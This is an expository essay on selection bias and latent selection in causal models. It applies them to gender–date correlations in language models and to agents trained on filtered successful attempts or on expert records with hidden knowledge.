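Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, use a simpler example. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter motor works. Suppose each fails independently with probability 0.1. A car then fails to start with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A mechanic sees only the cars that do not start.

| | All cars | Cars in the garage |
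|---|---|---|
| Flat battery only | 9% | 47.4% |
| Broken starter only | 9% | 47.4% |
| Both faults | 1% | 5.3% |
| Neither fault | 81% | 0% |

In the garage, a car has a flat battery with probability 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and a broken starter with the same probability. If the faults were independent there, a car would have both with probability 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.28. The actual probability is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05, and the correlation coefficient is −0.9. More generally, if each fault has probability δ among all cars, the correlation in the garage is −(1 − δ). It gets stronger as the faults get rarer because every car in the garage has at least one fault, and rarer faults are less likely to coincide.

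The mechanic can use this correlation. If the battery is charged, the starter must be broken, while if the battery is flat, the starter is broken with only the usual probability of 0.1. The selection also affects how often a repair works. Putting a charged battery in every car in the garage would start 47% of them, but someone who relied on the figures for all cars would expect to start 90%.

Neither fault causes the other, and they have no common cause. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the more general principle that if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other, they have a common cause, they are subject to latent selection, or some combination of these is true. Selection is latent if the data contain no record of it, and the mechanic might not even be aware of it.

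### How a two-headed arrow can mean selection

Chen and colleagues derive this principle with what they call a conditioning operation, which turns a causal model with selection into an ordinary causal model of the selected group. It applies to structural causal models, which have independent error terms like the models in Verma and Pearl's proof. For the garage, it works as follows:

1. Merge the error terms that become dependent under selection. One error term determines whether the battery has failed and another whether the starter has, so they become a single variable with four possible values.
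2. Replace the probabilities of those values with their probabilities given the selection, which are the figures in the right-hand column of the table.
3. Remove the selection variable, which is whether the car started that morning. If anything else in the model depends on it, substitute the formula for it.

Everything else stays the same, so a car in the garage still starts exactly when both parts work. The new model doesn't include selection, but it correctly predicts that a charged battery will start 47% of the cars.

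After the merger, the battery and the starter share an error term. Causal graphs show this as a two-headed arrow, battery ↔ starter, which researchers usually take to mean a hidden common cause. In the garage it means selection, and in other cases it could mean both. Judea Pearl had already advised researchers to draw such an arrow between any two variables unless both a common cause and selection bias were unlikely. Chen and colleagues justified this advice mathematically. Their result also shows that error terms can be dependent without a common cause, as they are for the cars in the garage, which leaves a gap in Schölkopf and colleagues' argument that dependent error terms must have a common cause missing from the graph.

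The two-headed arrow is useful when researchers don't know how their cases were selected. A study of early COVID-19 deaths in China and Italy found that patients' ages were correlated with their country. The study's diagram has an arrow from country to age, which implies that assigning people to a different country would immediately change their ages. Chen and colleagues would draw a two-headed arrow instead. The two populations had different age distributions before the outbreak, and the records included only infected people, whose risk of infection may have depended on both age and country. A two-headed arrow can represent either explanation or both.

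The operation has a limitation when we intervene on ancestors of the selection variable, meaning anything that influences it directly or indirectly. Suppose someone had charged every battery the night before. Of the cars now in the garage, 47% would have started that morning. But charging the batteries would also have changed which cars came to the garage. Only cars with broken starters would have come, and none of them would have started. The new model gives the first answer, for the cars now in the garage, but not the second, for the cars that would have been there after the intervention.

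Chen and colleagues also give a linear example. Let T affect X with strength α, and let Y equal X + βT plus noise. If we select individuals with a particular value of X, their Y would be α + β higher if their T were one unit higher, because X would change too. If we instead raise T by one unit first and then select individuals with that value of X, the average Y rises only by β.

Chen and colleagues therefore mark the ancestors of the selection variable as variables that one shouldn't intervene on in the new model. The mechanic can still replace a battery, since doing so in the garage cannot affect whether the car started that morning. They also proved that no other operation could avoid the problem in general, because for some models with selection, no ordinary structural causal model correctly predicts the effects of every intervention.

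### Does selection refute Reichenbach?

Reichenbach's principle, as usually stated, has no exception for selected data. The two faults are correlated among the cars in the garage, yet neither causes the other and they share no common cause. The correlation is not due to chance, because it would persist however many cars the garage took in. The failure to start explains the correlation, but it is an effect of the faults, not a cause. Restricting the principle to unselected populations might leave it with nothing to apply to. Even the cars on the road are selected, since they are the ones that nobody has scrapped, and Chen and colleagues treat being alive in early 2020 as selection. If defenders can call a population selected whenever it provides a counterexample, no evidence could count against the principle.

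If Reichenbach's principle did cover selected groups, two coins would be enough to refute it. If we toss them many times and keep only the tosses on which they match, the coins are perfectly correlated in the tosses we keep, although neither influences the other. Reichenbach can hardly have meant to deny this, and his rule against explaining an association by its effects suggests that he knew about such cases. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, make the restriction explicit for the causal Markov condition, which they point out doesn't hold for arbitrary subpopulations. They assume that every population was selected from some wider one in which the condition holds, once we include enough variables. For the garage, the wider population is all cars.

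Spirtes and colleagues also answer the worry that every population is selected. By their definition, there is no selection bias if selection leaves the independences between variables unchanged, as it does when it has no causal connection to the variables being studied. If people scrap cars only because of rust, and rust has nothing to do with batteries or starters, then scrapping does not make battery and starter faults dependent.

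The defence seems right about what Reichenbach meant, as long as its supporters can describe the selection process rather than merely assume one. Otherwise they could explain away any correlation, because a process that admits each combination of values at a suitable rate can make two independent variables correlate to any degree. This also makes the principle of Chen and colleagues easy to satisfy, so anyone who appeals to latent selection should have separate evidence for it.

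However, the restricted principle is harder to use. A table of flat batteries and broken starters doesn't show that the cars that started are missing, so someone who has only the table can't infer a cause from the correlation and has to consider selection as well.

### Recovering facts about the whole population

The mechanic only needs to know about the cars in the garage, but the manufacturer would want to know about all cars, and more garage records won't help with that. Spirtes and colleagues distinguish errors due to chance, which larger samples tend to reduce, from selection bias, which they do not reduce. With a million garage records, the manufacturer's estimate of the correlation would be very close to −0.9, but the correlation among all cars would still be zero.

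Researchers can still recover some facts about the whole population from selected data. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) call p(y | x) recoverable if any two models that fit the causal graph and give the same distribution for the selected data also give the same p(y | x) for the population. They prove that, without outside data or further assumptions, p(y | x) is recoverable exactly when the graph implies that selection is independent of Y given X.

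Suppose people who took a job-training programme are more likely to respond to a survey about it, but earnings make no difference to whether people respond. The survey will contain too many trainees, but the proportion of trainees with high earnings will be correct, so it is recoverable.

Now suppose that earnings do affect who responds, which Bareinboim and colleagues note is typical of such studies. Half of the trainees and half of the other people have high earnings. High earners respond with probability 0.9 and low earners with probability 0.3, so the proportion of high earners among the respondents in each group is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. In a second population, 75% of each group have high earnings and everyone responds with probability 0.6. The two populations produce the same data and the same response rate. A researcher could not tell them apart even with ten million responses, and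 so could not recover the proportion of trainees with high earnings.

Assigning people to the training at random wouldn't help either. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, stress that randomised experiments don't remove selection bias. Random assignment prevents other factors from influencing who gets the training, but it doesn't stop earnings from influencing who responds.

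The odds ratio can still be recovered if selection depends only on the outcome, as the formula for hospital patients implies. In Kraus's first example, 9.1% of smokers in the hospital data have lung cancer, compared with 0.1% of smokers in the population, yet the data correctly show no association between smoking and lung cancer. If both the training and earnings affected who responded to the survey, even the odds ratio could be wrong.

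Outside data can sometimes solve the problem. Suppose that age affects both earnings and who responds, and that earnings have no effect of their own on responding. Researchers can use the survey to estimate the proportion of high earners among trainees of each age, then weight these estimates by the ages of all trainees, which they can get from the programme's records. In the notation of Bareinboim and colleagues, where S = 1 means that a person is in the data and c is the person's age,

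p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c, S = 1) × p(c | x)

with the sum taken over all ages. This works for any set of variables that makes selection independent of the outcome, given the training.

Another option is to make stronger assumptions. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses a model of women's employment in which the outcome directly affects selection, so the causal effect can't be recovered from the graph alone. The economist James Heckman's correction for selection relies on the additional assumptions that relationships are linear and errors are normally distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, the correction may be wrong too.

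Researchers who don't know the causal graph can sometimes learn part of it from selected data. If they have only two correlated variables, they can't distinguish causation from a common cause or selection. Spirtes and colleagues showed that with more variables, some patterns of dependence and independence can establish that one variable causes another, even if there may be hidden variables and selection. Their method assumes faithfulness and that the selected group has the same causal graph as the population. The second assumption would fail for a sample of men if a drug affected survival only in women.

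For a machine-learning classifier with input X and label Y, recovering p(y | x) means learning the right probability of each label for a given input. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies the ways selection affects medical training data. Quality control may remove blurred images, which makes selection depend on the image. A model can still learn the right probabilities for clear images, but it learns nothing about blurred ones. Hospital admission makes selection depend on the disease, so the disease may be more common in the training data than in the population. People assembling a benchmark dataset may choose cases by both image and diagnosis, which can create a correlation between the two that is absent outside the dataset.

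## Pronouns and dates in language-model training text

Few people who assemble training text for a language model choose documents by gender, yet the gender of the people in the text varies with the dates and places it describes. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, attributes this to selection, the process that makes flat batteries and broken starters correlate among cars in a garage. About half of all teenagers were girls in both 1820 and 1990, so the year doesn't help predict whether an unnamed teenager was a "he" or a "she". In Wikipedia biographies, however, gender does vary with date and place, because people seldom become notable enough for one without access to resources, and women's access has grown over time and still varies between countries.

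Suppose one man in 1,000 gets a biography in every generation, compared with one woman in 10,000 around 1850 and one in 2,000 around 2000. Women are then 9% of the people with biographies in the earlier period and 33% in the later one, although they are half the population in both. Date correlates with gender here because the gap between men's and women's rates narrows. If women had always received biographies at a tenth of the men's rate, they would be 9% in both periods, and the date would not predict gender even though women would be badly underrepresented.

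In McMilin's causal graph, date and gender both influence access, which influences who gets into the dataset. If a sentence contains no clue to gender, the only path from its text to the missing pronoun is

text ← date → access ← gender → pronoun

Access is a collider on this path. Selection into the dataset opens the path because it is an effect of access. Since selection also depends on the pronoun given the text, the result of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that the correct probabilities for the whole population cannot be recovered from the dataset alone.

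McMilin tested BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words, on sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". The years ran from 1801 to 2011, and the countries were the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality. The sentences left out old age because women outlive men. In the larger version of each model, the probability of female words such as "she" rose with the year, with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. The probability of male words fell only weakly (−0.12 and −0.29), apparently because both models used more gendered words of either kind for years after 2000. BERT's fitted probability rose by about 7 percentage points for female words and fell by about 11 for male words from the bottom of the country ranking to the top.

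The date affects the predicted pronoun much less when the sentence makes the person's gender clear. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) put different years in front of "The doctor told the woman that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination". Going from the earliest year to the latest changed the larger RoBERTa's probabilities by 0.5 percentage points. With "the patient" in place of "the woman", the change was 9.3 points. The models seem to use the date mainly when the sentence doesn't indicate gender, which could affect translation from languages whose pronouns don't mark it.

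### Selection or real historical change?

The main rival explanation is that the text is accurate. Men held nearly all the parliamentary seats, army commissions and professorships in 1850, so a complete record of the people in those positions would also pair early dates with "he". The period would then be a common cause of both the dates in a text and who held the positions it describes. Text does track such changes. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) reports that, among models fine-tuned on books from successive decades, the share of women in responses about leadership jumped from 4% to 12% in the 1990s, when more women were entering corporate leadership.

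The two explanations overlap, because McMilin's "access" already includes much of this history, and they differ mainly in the population they start from. One starts from all people, among whom gender is independent of the year, so the correlation appears only when we select those who held office. The other starts from office-holders, among whom the correlation existed before anyone wrote about them. Either way, the models are wrong about teenagers, since barring women from parliament did not change how many girls there were.

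If Wikipedia's editors wrote biographies of all the nineteenth-century women who had achieved as much as the men it already covers, the correlation would weaken considerably if biographers had overlooked many such women, but only slightly if exclusion from office had left few to write about. McMilin's experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure what the models learned and not who is missing from the text. McMilin acknowledges that the graph comes from intuition and domain knowledge. Real exclusion probably accounts for a good part of the correlation.

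One useful check would be to compare the share of women in the text with the share in the occupation, for occupations that many women already had in the nineteenth century, such as novelist or actor. Another would be to edit the training text, as *Rewriting History* (2025) does for professions, altering how often they occur with each pronoun and measuring the effect on a model's gender bias. The same could be done with years, though it would show only that the text causes the predictions, not how the text came to be that way.

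A change in usage could also contribute, because writers long used "he" for a person of unknown sex. Old text would therefore favour "he" even if it covered men and women equally. This is a poor explanation for BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of recent novels, but it may matter for models trained on old books.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

McMilin repeated the test in 2024 with 3,000 sentences and models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, then OpenAI's latest. The correlations depended little on model size, which varied a thousandfold, and more on training after pretraining, particularly fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Among sentences that did not determine the pronoun, changing the year moved the probabilities by more than half a percentage point in 79% for the larger RoBERTa, 24% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-4 Turbo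 Preview. By this rough measure, the effect did not simply fade with each new model. McMilin suspects that the training data for some of the GPT models included these well-known test sentences, which could have weakened the effect.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the date test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence about current models is indirect. The most informative evidence comes from OLMo 3, because its developer released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked each copy of the 7-billion-parameter version for stories about workers of unspecified gender in 15 occupations. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those for the original pretrained model after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14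 times after reinforcement learning. But occupational stereotypes remained, and across all the copies the odds that a secretary was female were more than 1,000 times the odds for a carpenter.

Later training therefore changed the overall share of women much more than it changed the pattern learned from text. If dates work the same way, later training would make a model write "she" more often for every year, but still less often for 1850 than for 2000. The source of the shift is unclear. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the fine-tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations there were of men. Other models show a similar shift. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models and found that at least 80% of characters were female in 35 of 106 occupations, while at least 80% were male in only five.

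The shift towards women doesn't extend to every kind of story. According to GeekWire, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 made animal characters male in 65% and 63% of stories, and no model in the comparison made more than 4% of them female. A history of men holding office doesn't explain this pattern. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models directly about gender associations in four countries, the answers correlated closely with local surveys (r = 0.81). Across 22 roles, these answers averaged 44% male, while the models' stories averaged 66%.

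Dates still influence how current models portray women. *Chronologic* (2026) found that when GPT-6 writes in the style of a given year, a classifier usually dates the text to within four years of the target. However, the model tends to exaggerate differences from modern norms, and its female characters can become implausibly pious. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), by contrast, naming a year in the prompt did little on average to bring models' predictions closer to that year's survey results.

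A repeat of McMilin's test would need different prompts. The original prompt asked the GPT models for "the gendered pronoun missing in this sentence", and *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts which hint at a test of gender bias make models more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he". A date effect found in isolated sentences might also disappear in longer text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) added a sentence containing a pronoun for somebody else, which should have been irrelevant. That pronoun became the best predictor of the models' choice between "he" and "she", and the correlation with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

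### What people write down, collect and keep

Text is already selective before anyone collects it, because writers leave out what readers already know. This is called reporting bias. People mention that a banana is blue but seldom that it is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that the colours language models associated with objects matched the text better than they matched human perception, and exaggerated the text's bias by about 5% for objects with one typical colour. Such a model could associate bananas too strongly with blue. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) concluded that very large models can overcome some biases of this kind.

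*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) examined 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia, and found little sign that writers mention gender more often when it is unusual for an occupation, as they might mention a banana's color if it were blue. Reddit users mentioned gender, whether male or female, more often for occupations where most workers are women (r = 0.49). This could produce a false correlation. Suppose that 10% of nurses and 98% of carpenters are men, and that writers specify "male" for one male nurse in 20 but only one male carpenter in 2,000. Then "male nurse" would make up 0.5% of references to nurses, and "male carpenter" 0.05% of references to carpenters. Anyone who counted only these phrases would wrongly conclude that men prefer nursing to carpentry.

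Pronoun counts also depend on what people preserve, digitise and collect. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes a corpus of 16 billion words from nineteenth-century documents, with 218 million masculine pronouns and 44 million feminine ones, a ratio of about five to one. It attributes this to men's dominance of authorship, politics, scientific publishing and parliamentary records. If someone combined this corpus with modern text that had a more even ratio, an early date would predict "he" even in sentences about ordinary people. Modern web text is also imbalanced. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found that only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Compared with US labour statistics, Dolma under-represented women in most occupations.

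Developers then filter the text for quality. RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, while BERT's did not. McMilin replaced the years in the test sentences with the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters. The probability of female words rose along this list for RoBERTa (r = 0.34) but hardly at all for BERT (r = 0.05). A filter based on upvotes might therefore link subjects such as space or food to a gender. The evidence is weak, as McMilin acknowledges, because some forum names are not gender-neutral. RoBERTa also had more training data, and some of the names may never have appeared in BERT's. A proper test would train the same model with and without the filter.

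### Is a corpus a sample of anything?

Describing documents as selected assumes that they came from a wider population. We can always define probabilities by drawing a document at random from the finished corpus, just as we could pick a year at random from Sober's table. But conclusions about anything beyond the corpus usually require the documents to be independent draws, and they may not be independent because documents quote, translate and copy one another.

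Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 biographies, but these are 100 originals that each appear on 1,000 websites. If dates and gender were unrelated, the usual formula would give chance correlations a standard deviation of about 0.003. The true figure would be about 0.1, because there are only 100 independent observations. Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find, and it is unclear whether two biographies based on the same obituary count as one observation or two. It is often more accurate to think of a corpus as a single object with a complicated history than as a sample.

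Physicist Dominik Janzing and computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a version of the common cause principle that applies to single objects. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, replace probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the text x, and K(x, y) the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The information the two texts share is, up to a small constant,

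I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

If two biographies need 10,000 bits each on their own but only 11,000 together, they share 9,000 bits. According to the algorithmic principle, when the number of shared bits is significantly above zero, one text influenced the other or something else influenced both.

If two people each wrote down the same 1,000 binary digits, we would suspect copying, unless the digits were the beginning of π. A short program can print those digits, so the shared information is small, and both people could easily have thought of π independently. Conversely, an encrypted copy shares a great deal of information with the original, but without the key there may be no practical way to detect this.

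Janzing and Schölkopf also restate the causal Markov condition in terms of compression. Given the shortest description of a text's direct causes, texts that it did not influence can't help compress it further. For example, if two websites independently adapted the same biography, they should share almost no information beyond what is in the original. An elaborate error that appears on both sites but not in the original would point to another connection between them.

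### What the algorithmic principle rescues

This version detects copying and also gives the right answer about nonsense correlations. The levels of two independent random walks may be highly correlated, but neither walk's history helps to compress the other's, because their steps are unrelated. Two quantities that rise by simple fixed rules share little information because, like two copies of π, each can be generated by a short program. Sober's sea levels and bread prices therefore don't refute the algorithmic principle, and we don't have to decide whether yearly figures are draws from a distribution.

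Applying it to a corpus is much harder. Any two long English texts share information because both are in English, so the principle trivially implies that they have a common past. We can avoid this by measuring only what they share beyond a description of the language, but the result then depends on what we count as background. No program can calculate K for every text, so researchers approximate it, for example with the minimum description length principle discussed in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021). These approximations can miss structure that two texts share. There is also no general threshold for how much shared information is significant.

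The principle also doesn't tell us whether selection produced a correlation. If somebody tosses two coins repeatedly and keeps only the tosses on which they match, the two lists of results share all their information, even though neither coin influences the other. The lists' common past is the decision about which tosses to keep. The years and pronouns in a set of biographies also share information, which could come from the exclusion of women from public life or from biographers' choices about whom to include. That information doesn't tell us which pronoun to expect for a teenager in 1850.

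## Agents trained on records of successful actions

Developers often let an AI agent attempt many tasks, then train a model only on the records of successful attempts. If success depends partly on luck, these records misrepresent the effects of actions.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble pays 0.6 on average, so the safe action is better. We have records of 100 attempts at each, and we keep only those that paid at least 1. This leaves all 100 safe attempts and about 20 gambles, all of which paid 3. An agent that estimates average payoffs from these records will estimate 3 for the gamble and choose it over the safe action.

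As with the cars in the garage, the cause is selection on a collider. The action and luck both influence the payoff, and the payoff determines which records are kept. More records of successful actions would not help, because the agent cannot tell how often the gamble wins without the discarded records. Twenty winning gambles could come from 100 attempts with a 0.2 chance of winning or from 25 attempts with a 0.8 chance. In the second case, the gamble would be worth 2.4 and the agent would be right to take it.

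The harm depends on how the agent uses the records. If it copies each action as often as it appears in them, it will gamble one time in six and earn 0.93 on average, compared with 0.80 from copying the unfiltered records. If it uses the records to predict the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, it will gamble every time. Filtering can therefore improve imitation even though it makes predictions of outcomes less accurate.

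### Agents that ask for a high return

In the early 2020s several research groups built agents that had this problem even though nobody had discarded any records. They trained a sequence model, such as the Decision Transformer, to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the return (the total reward the agent went on to earn). To use the model, they specified a high return and took the action it predicted.

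Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. In situation s, with requested return g, it takes action a with probability

β(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the agent in the data took that action. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the share of each action among the records that earned g. In the example above, requesting 3 means always gambling, and requesting 1 means always playing safe.

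A better target fixes that example but not every one. In a case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added for illustration, a good action succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, but the agent in the data took the good action only 10% of the time. Good actions that succeeded make up 9% of the records (0.1 × 0.9), as do bad actions that succeeded (0.9 × 0.1). An agent that requests success, the better of the two possible returns, will therefore choose each action half the time and succeed in 50% of attempts, instead of the 90% it would get by always choosing the good action.

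They also proved that, under some further conditions, the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps, α is the probability of the requested return in the data, and ε is the highest probability that an action has anything other than its usual result. If every action always has the same result, ε is zero and the agent gets what it requests. Their experiments all used tasks of this deterministic kind, so they exposed a different weakness. In one, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, and the randomly wandering agent that supplied the data hardly ever finished with a positive return. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one.

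*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested the effect of chance. Its simplest task has one action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average to −2.5. If the data contain equal numbers of each action, a third of the records with a reward of 1 are gambles. An agent that requests a reward of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data it has. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned agent won at most 57% of games and did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 5% of them.

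Paster and colleagues proved that such an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a record met the goal doesn't help predict how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 3 fails this test, because it reveals that the gamble won. Their remedy, ESPER, works in three steps:

1. Sort the records into groups that help predict the agent's actions but carry no information about chance events in the environment.
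2. Calculate the average return in each group.
3. Train the agent to act on a requested average instead of a requested return.

In the gambling task, a group could contain all the records of one action, so losing gambles would count against winning ones. ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 in that task and won 81% of games of 2048. A conventional method that estimates the value of each action also earned 1.0 at gambling but won only 70% of its games of 2048. In the third test, Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes failed to block, ESPER averaged 0.99 out of 1. The size of its advantage over the return-conditioned agent is unclear, because that agent's score is 0.8 in the paper's results table but no more than 0.2 in its text.

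Brandfonbrener and colleagues preferred dynamic programming, which estimates an action's value from the average reward and the average value of the situations that follow. This method doesn't need a deterministic environment, though they acknowledge that versions using neural networks are often unstable. Both remedies need data that includes the failures. If someone has deleted the losing gambles from the data, the average for the gamble is still 3.

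Return conditioning is still used, for example in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analysed a simpler method, which copies the actions in the records with the highest returns, and found that it has essentially the same guarantees and limits as return conditioning. Developers now train many language-model agents with methods similar to this simpler one.

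### Language models trained on filtered successes

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes filtering for successful attempts as a standard way to train language-model agents. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks using three agent programs, kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test, and trained a smaller model on them. If Kimi K3 attempted each task once with each program, this filter removed about three-quarters of the attempts.

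An agent can succeed by a lucky guess, even though code that passes its tests once will usually pass them again. If it edits one of five files without reading any of them, the filter keeps the record only when the guess was right. A model trained on such records could learn to skip the reading. One precaution is to repeat each attempt. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) sampled four answers to each question and favoured questions on which the retained answers agreed, to screen out lucky guesses. Four independent guesses, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, would all be right only 0.16% of the time.

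No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of luck on language-model agents fine-tuned in this way. Researchers have mostly studied other drawbacks of filtering. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) reports that training on successes alone soon stops improving performance on hard tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that training on entire failed attempts makes a model worse, but that at most 24% of the steps in the failed attempts it examined were mistakes. It therefore uses a second model to choose which steps the agent learns from.

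*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) instead relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. This recovers useful data, but if the agent reached the new goal by chance, the relabelled record still attributes the result to its actions. The theorem of Paster and colleagues applies to such goals as well as to returns.

World models, which predict what will happen after an action, show the damage more clearly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models that predict the results of a robot arm's movements. After fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations, 90% of the models' predictions for actions that had actually failed looked like successes. The researchers then altered successful demonstrations to produce failures, verified them, and added them to the training data, which reduced this to 33%. In *MiraBench* (2026), a model predicted that a robot would lift a milk carton even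 though the model's instructions specified that the lift would fail. *MiraBench* attributes this error to training data that consisted mostly of successes.

Language models can make the same mistake without any fine-tuning. In an example from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a model with records of successful pickups in its prompt predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle from a bin, but nothing happened.

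Keeping only successful actions makes actions that sometimes work look more reliable than they are, and it hides the conditions under which other actions always fail. The soap bottle case is an example of the second effect, since the action would fail every time. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed attempts in the training data for this reason. Even a record of excellent decisions may be a poor source of training data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) cites evidence from board games that models trained on the best moves learn to predict good moves but not all the legal ones, and therefore also trains planners on random sequences of actions.

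Chance outcomes can also mislead an agent through its written memory. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 language models a choice between two tools in 256 invented settings. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. Each model wrote a lesson from a single run whose outcome the experimenter had assigned, and then a fresh copy of the model chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, copies with the resulting lesson in memory chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for copies with an irrelevant note.

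Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect, unlike in the gambling example. However, the models in this experiment could also see a log of at least 180 earlier runs with each tool, including the failures. The result suggests that a lucky success does little harm when the full record is available, but the experiment didn't test what happens when it is missing. The chance failures misled models mainly when the log lacked a note that failures were independent, so some models may have reasonably suspected that the better tool had just broken. The models had received different instructions for writing lessons from successes and from failures. Using a single instruction for both, which also allowed a lesson to recommend no change, reduced the 11.6% to 3.1%, though the experiment didn't separate the effects of these two changes.

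### When the expert knew more than the agent

Complete records can also mislead if the person who chose the actions knew something the agent doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records list the box opened and its contents but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. If the model then picks box 1 at random, it will still predict a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2.

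The prize's location is a common cause of the expert's choice and of what the expert finds, so Reichenbach's principle holds. It is a mistake, however, to treat the model's own choice as evidence about the location. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating it as an intervention, which means deleting the causal arrow from the location to the choice. The probability that the prize is in box 1, given do(choice = box 1), then remains 1/2.

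Hidden causes and filtering can produce identical data. Suppose a second person opens boxes at random and keeps only the records that contain a prize. That file will look like the expert's, with half the prizes in each box and no frogs. Restoring the discarded records would fix the second file but not the expert's, because the expert discarded none, and nobody could tell from the files alone which remedy was needed.

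The error can get worse with experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, change by a factor of

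(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 6 × 1/3 = 2

After losing on arm 3, the agent doubles its odds that arm 3 is the best. A win would have multiplied them by 18, so the agent becomes more confident in the arm it chose whatever the outcome. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it no longer counts its own choice as evidence. The factor of 6 then disappears, and a loss correctly cuts the odds to a third.

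Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each approach. The agent that treated its pulls as evidence settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two runs, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five of its 20 pulls. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

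The same reasoning applies to text. If a restaurant's chatbot generates the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu", it may continue as though someone who had seen the menu wrote it. Putting the menu in the prompt would largely solve the problem, because the menu would no longer be a hidden cause. A more general remedy is to let the agent act during training while the expert supplies the action they would have taken at each point, but this requires the expert to be available throughout. Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn the same thing from a fixed set of recordings.

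### Do causal world models help language-model agents?

An agent with a causal model could in principle avoid such errors. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) study agents that work with several connected components, such as a shop's payment and shipping systems. They prove that if a hidden factor influences both an agent's action and a later state, a model that predicts perfectly from past records can still make errors when the agent chooses the action itself, and that more records of the same kind won't remove these errors. In a simulation, strengthening the hidden factor raised such a model's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal graph stayed near 0.04. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the recorded action revealed more about the hidden factor.

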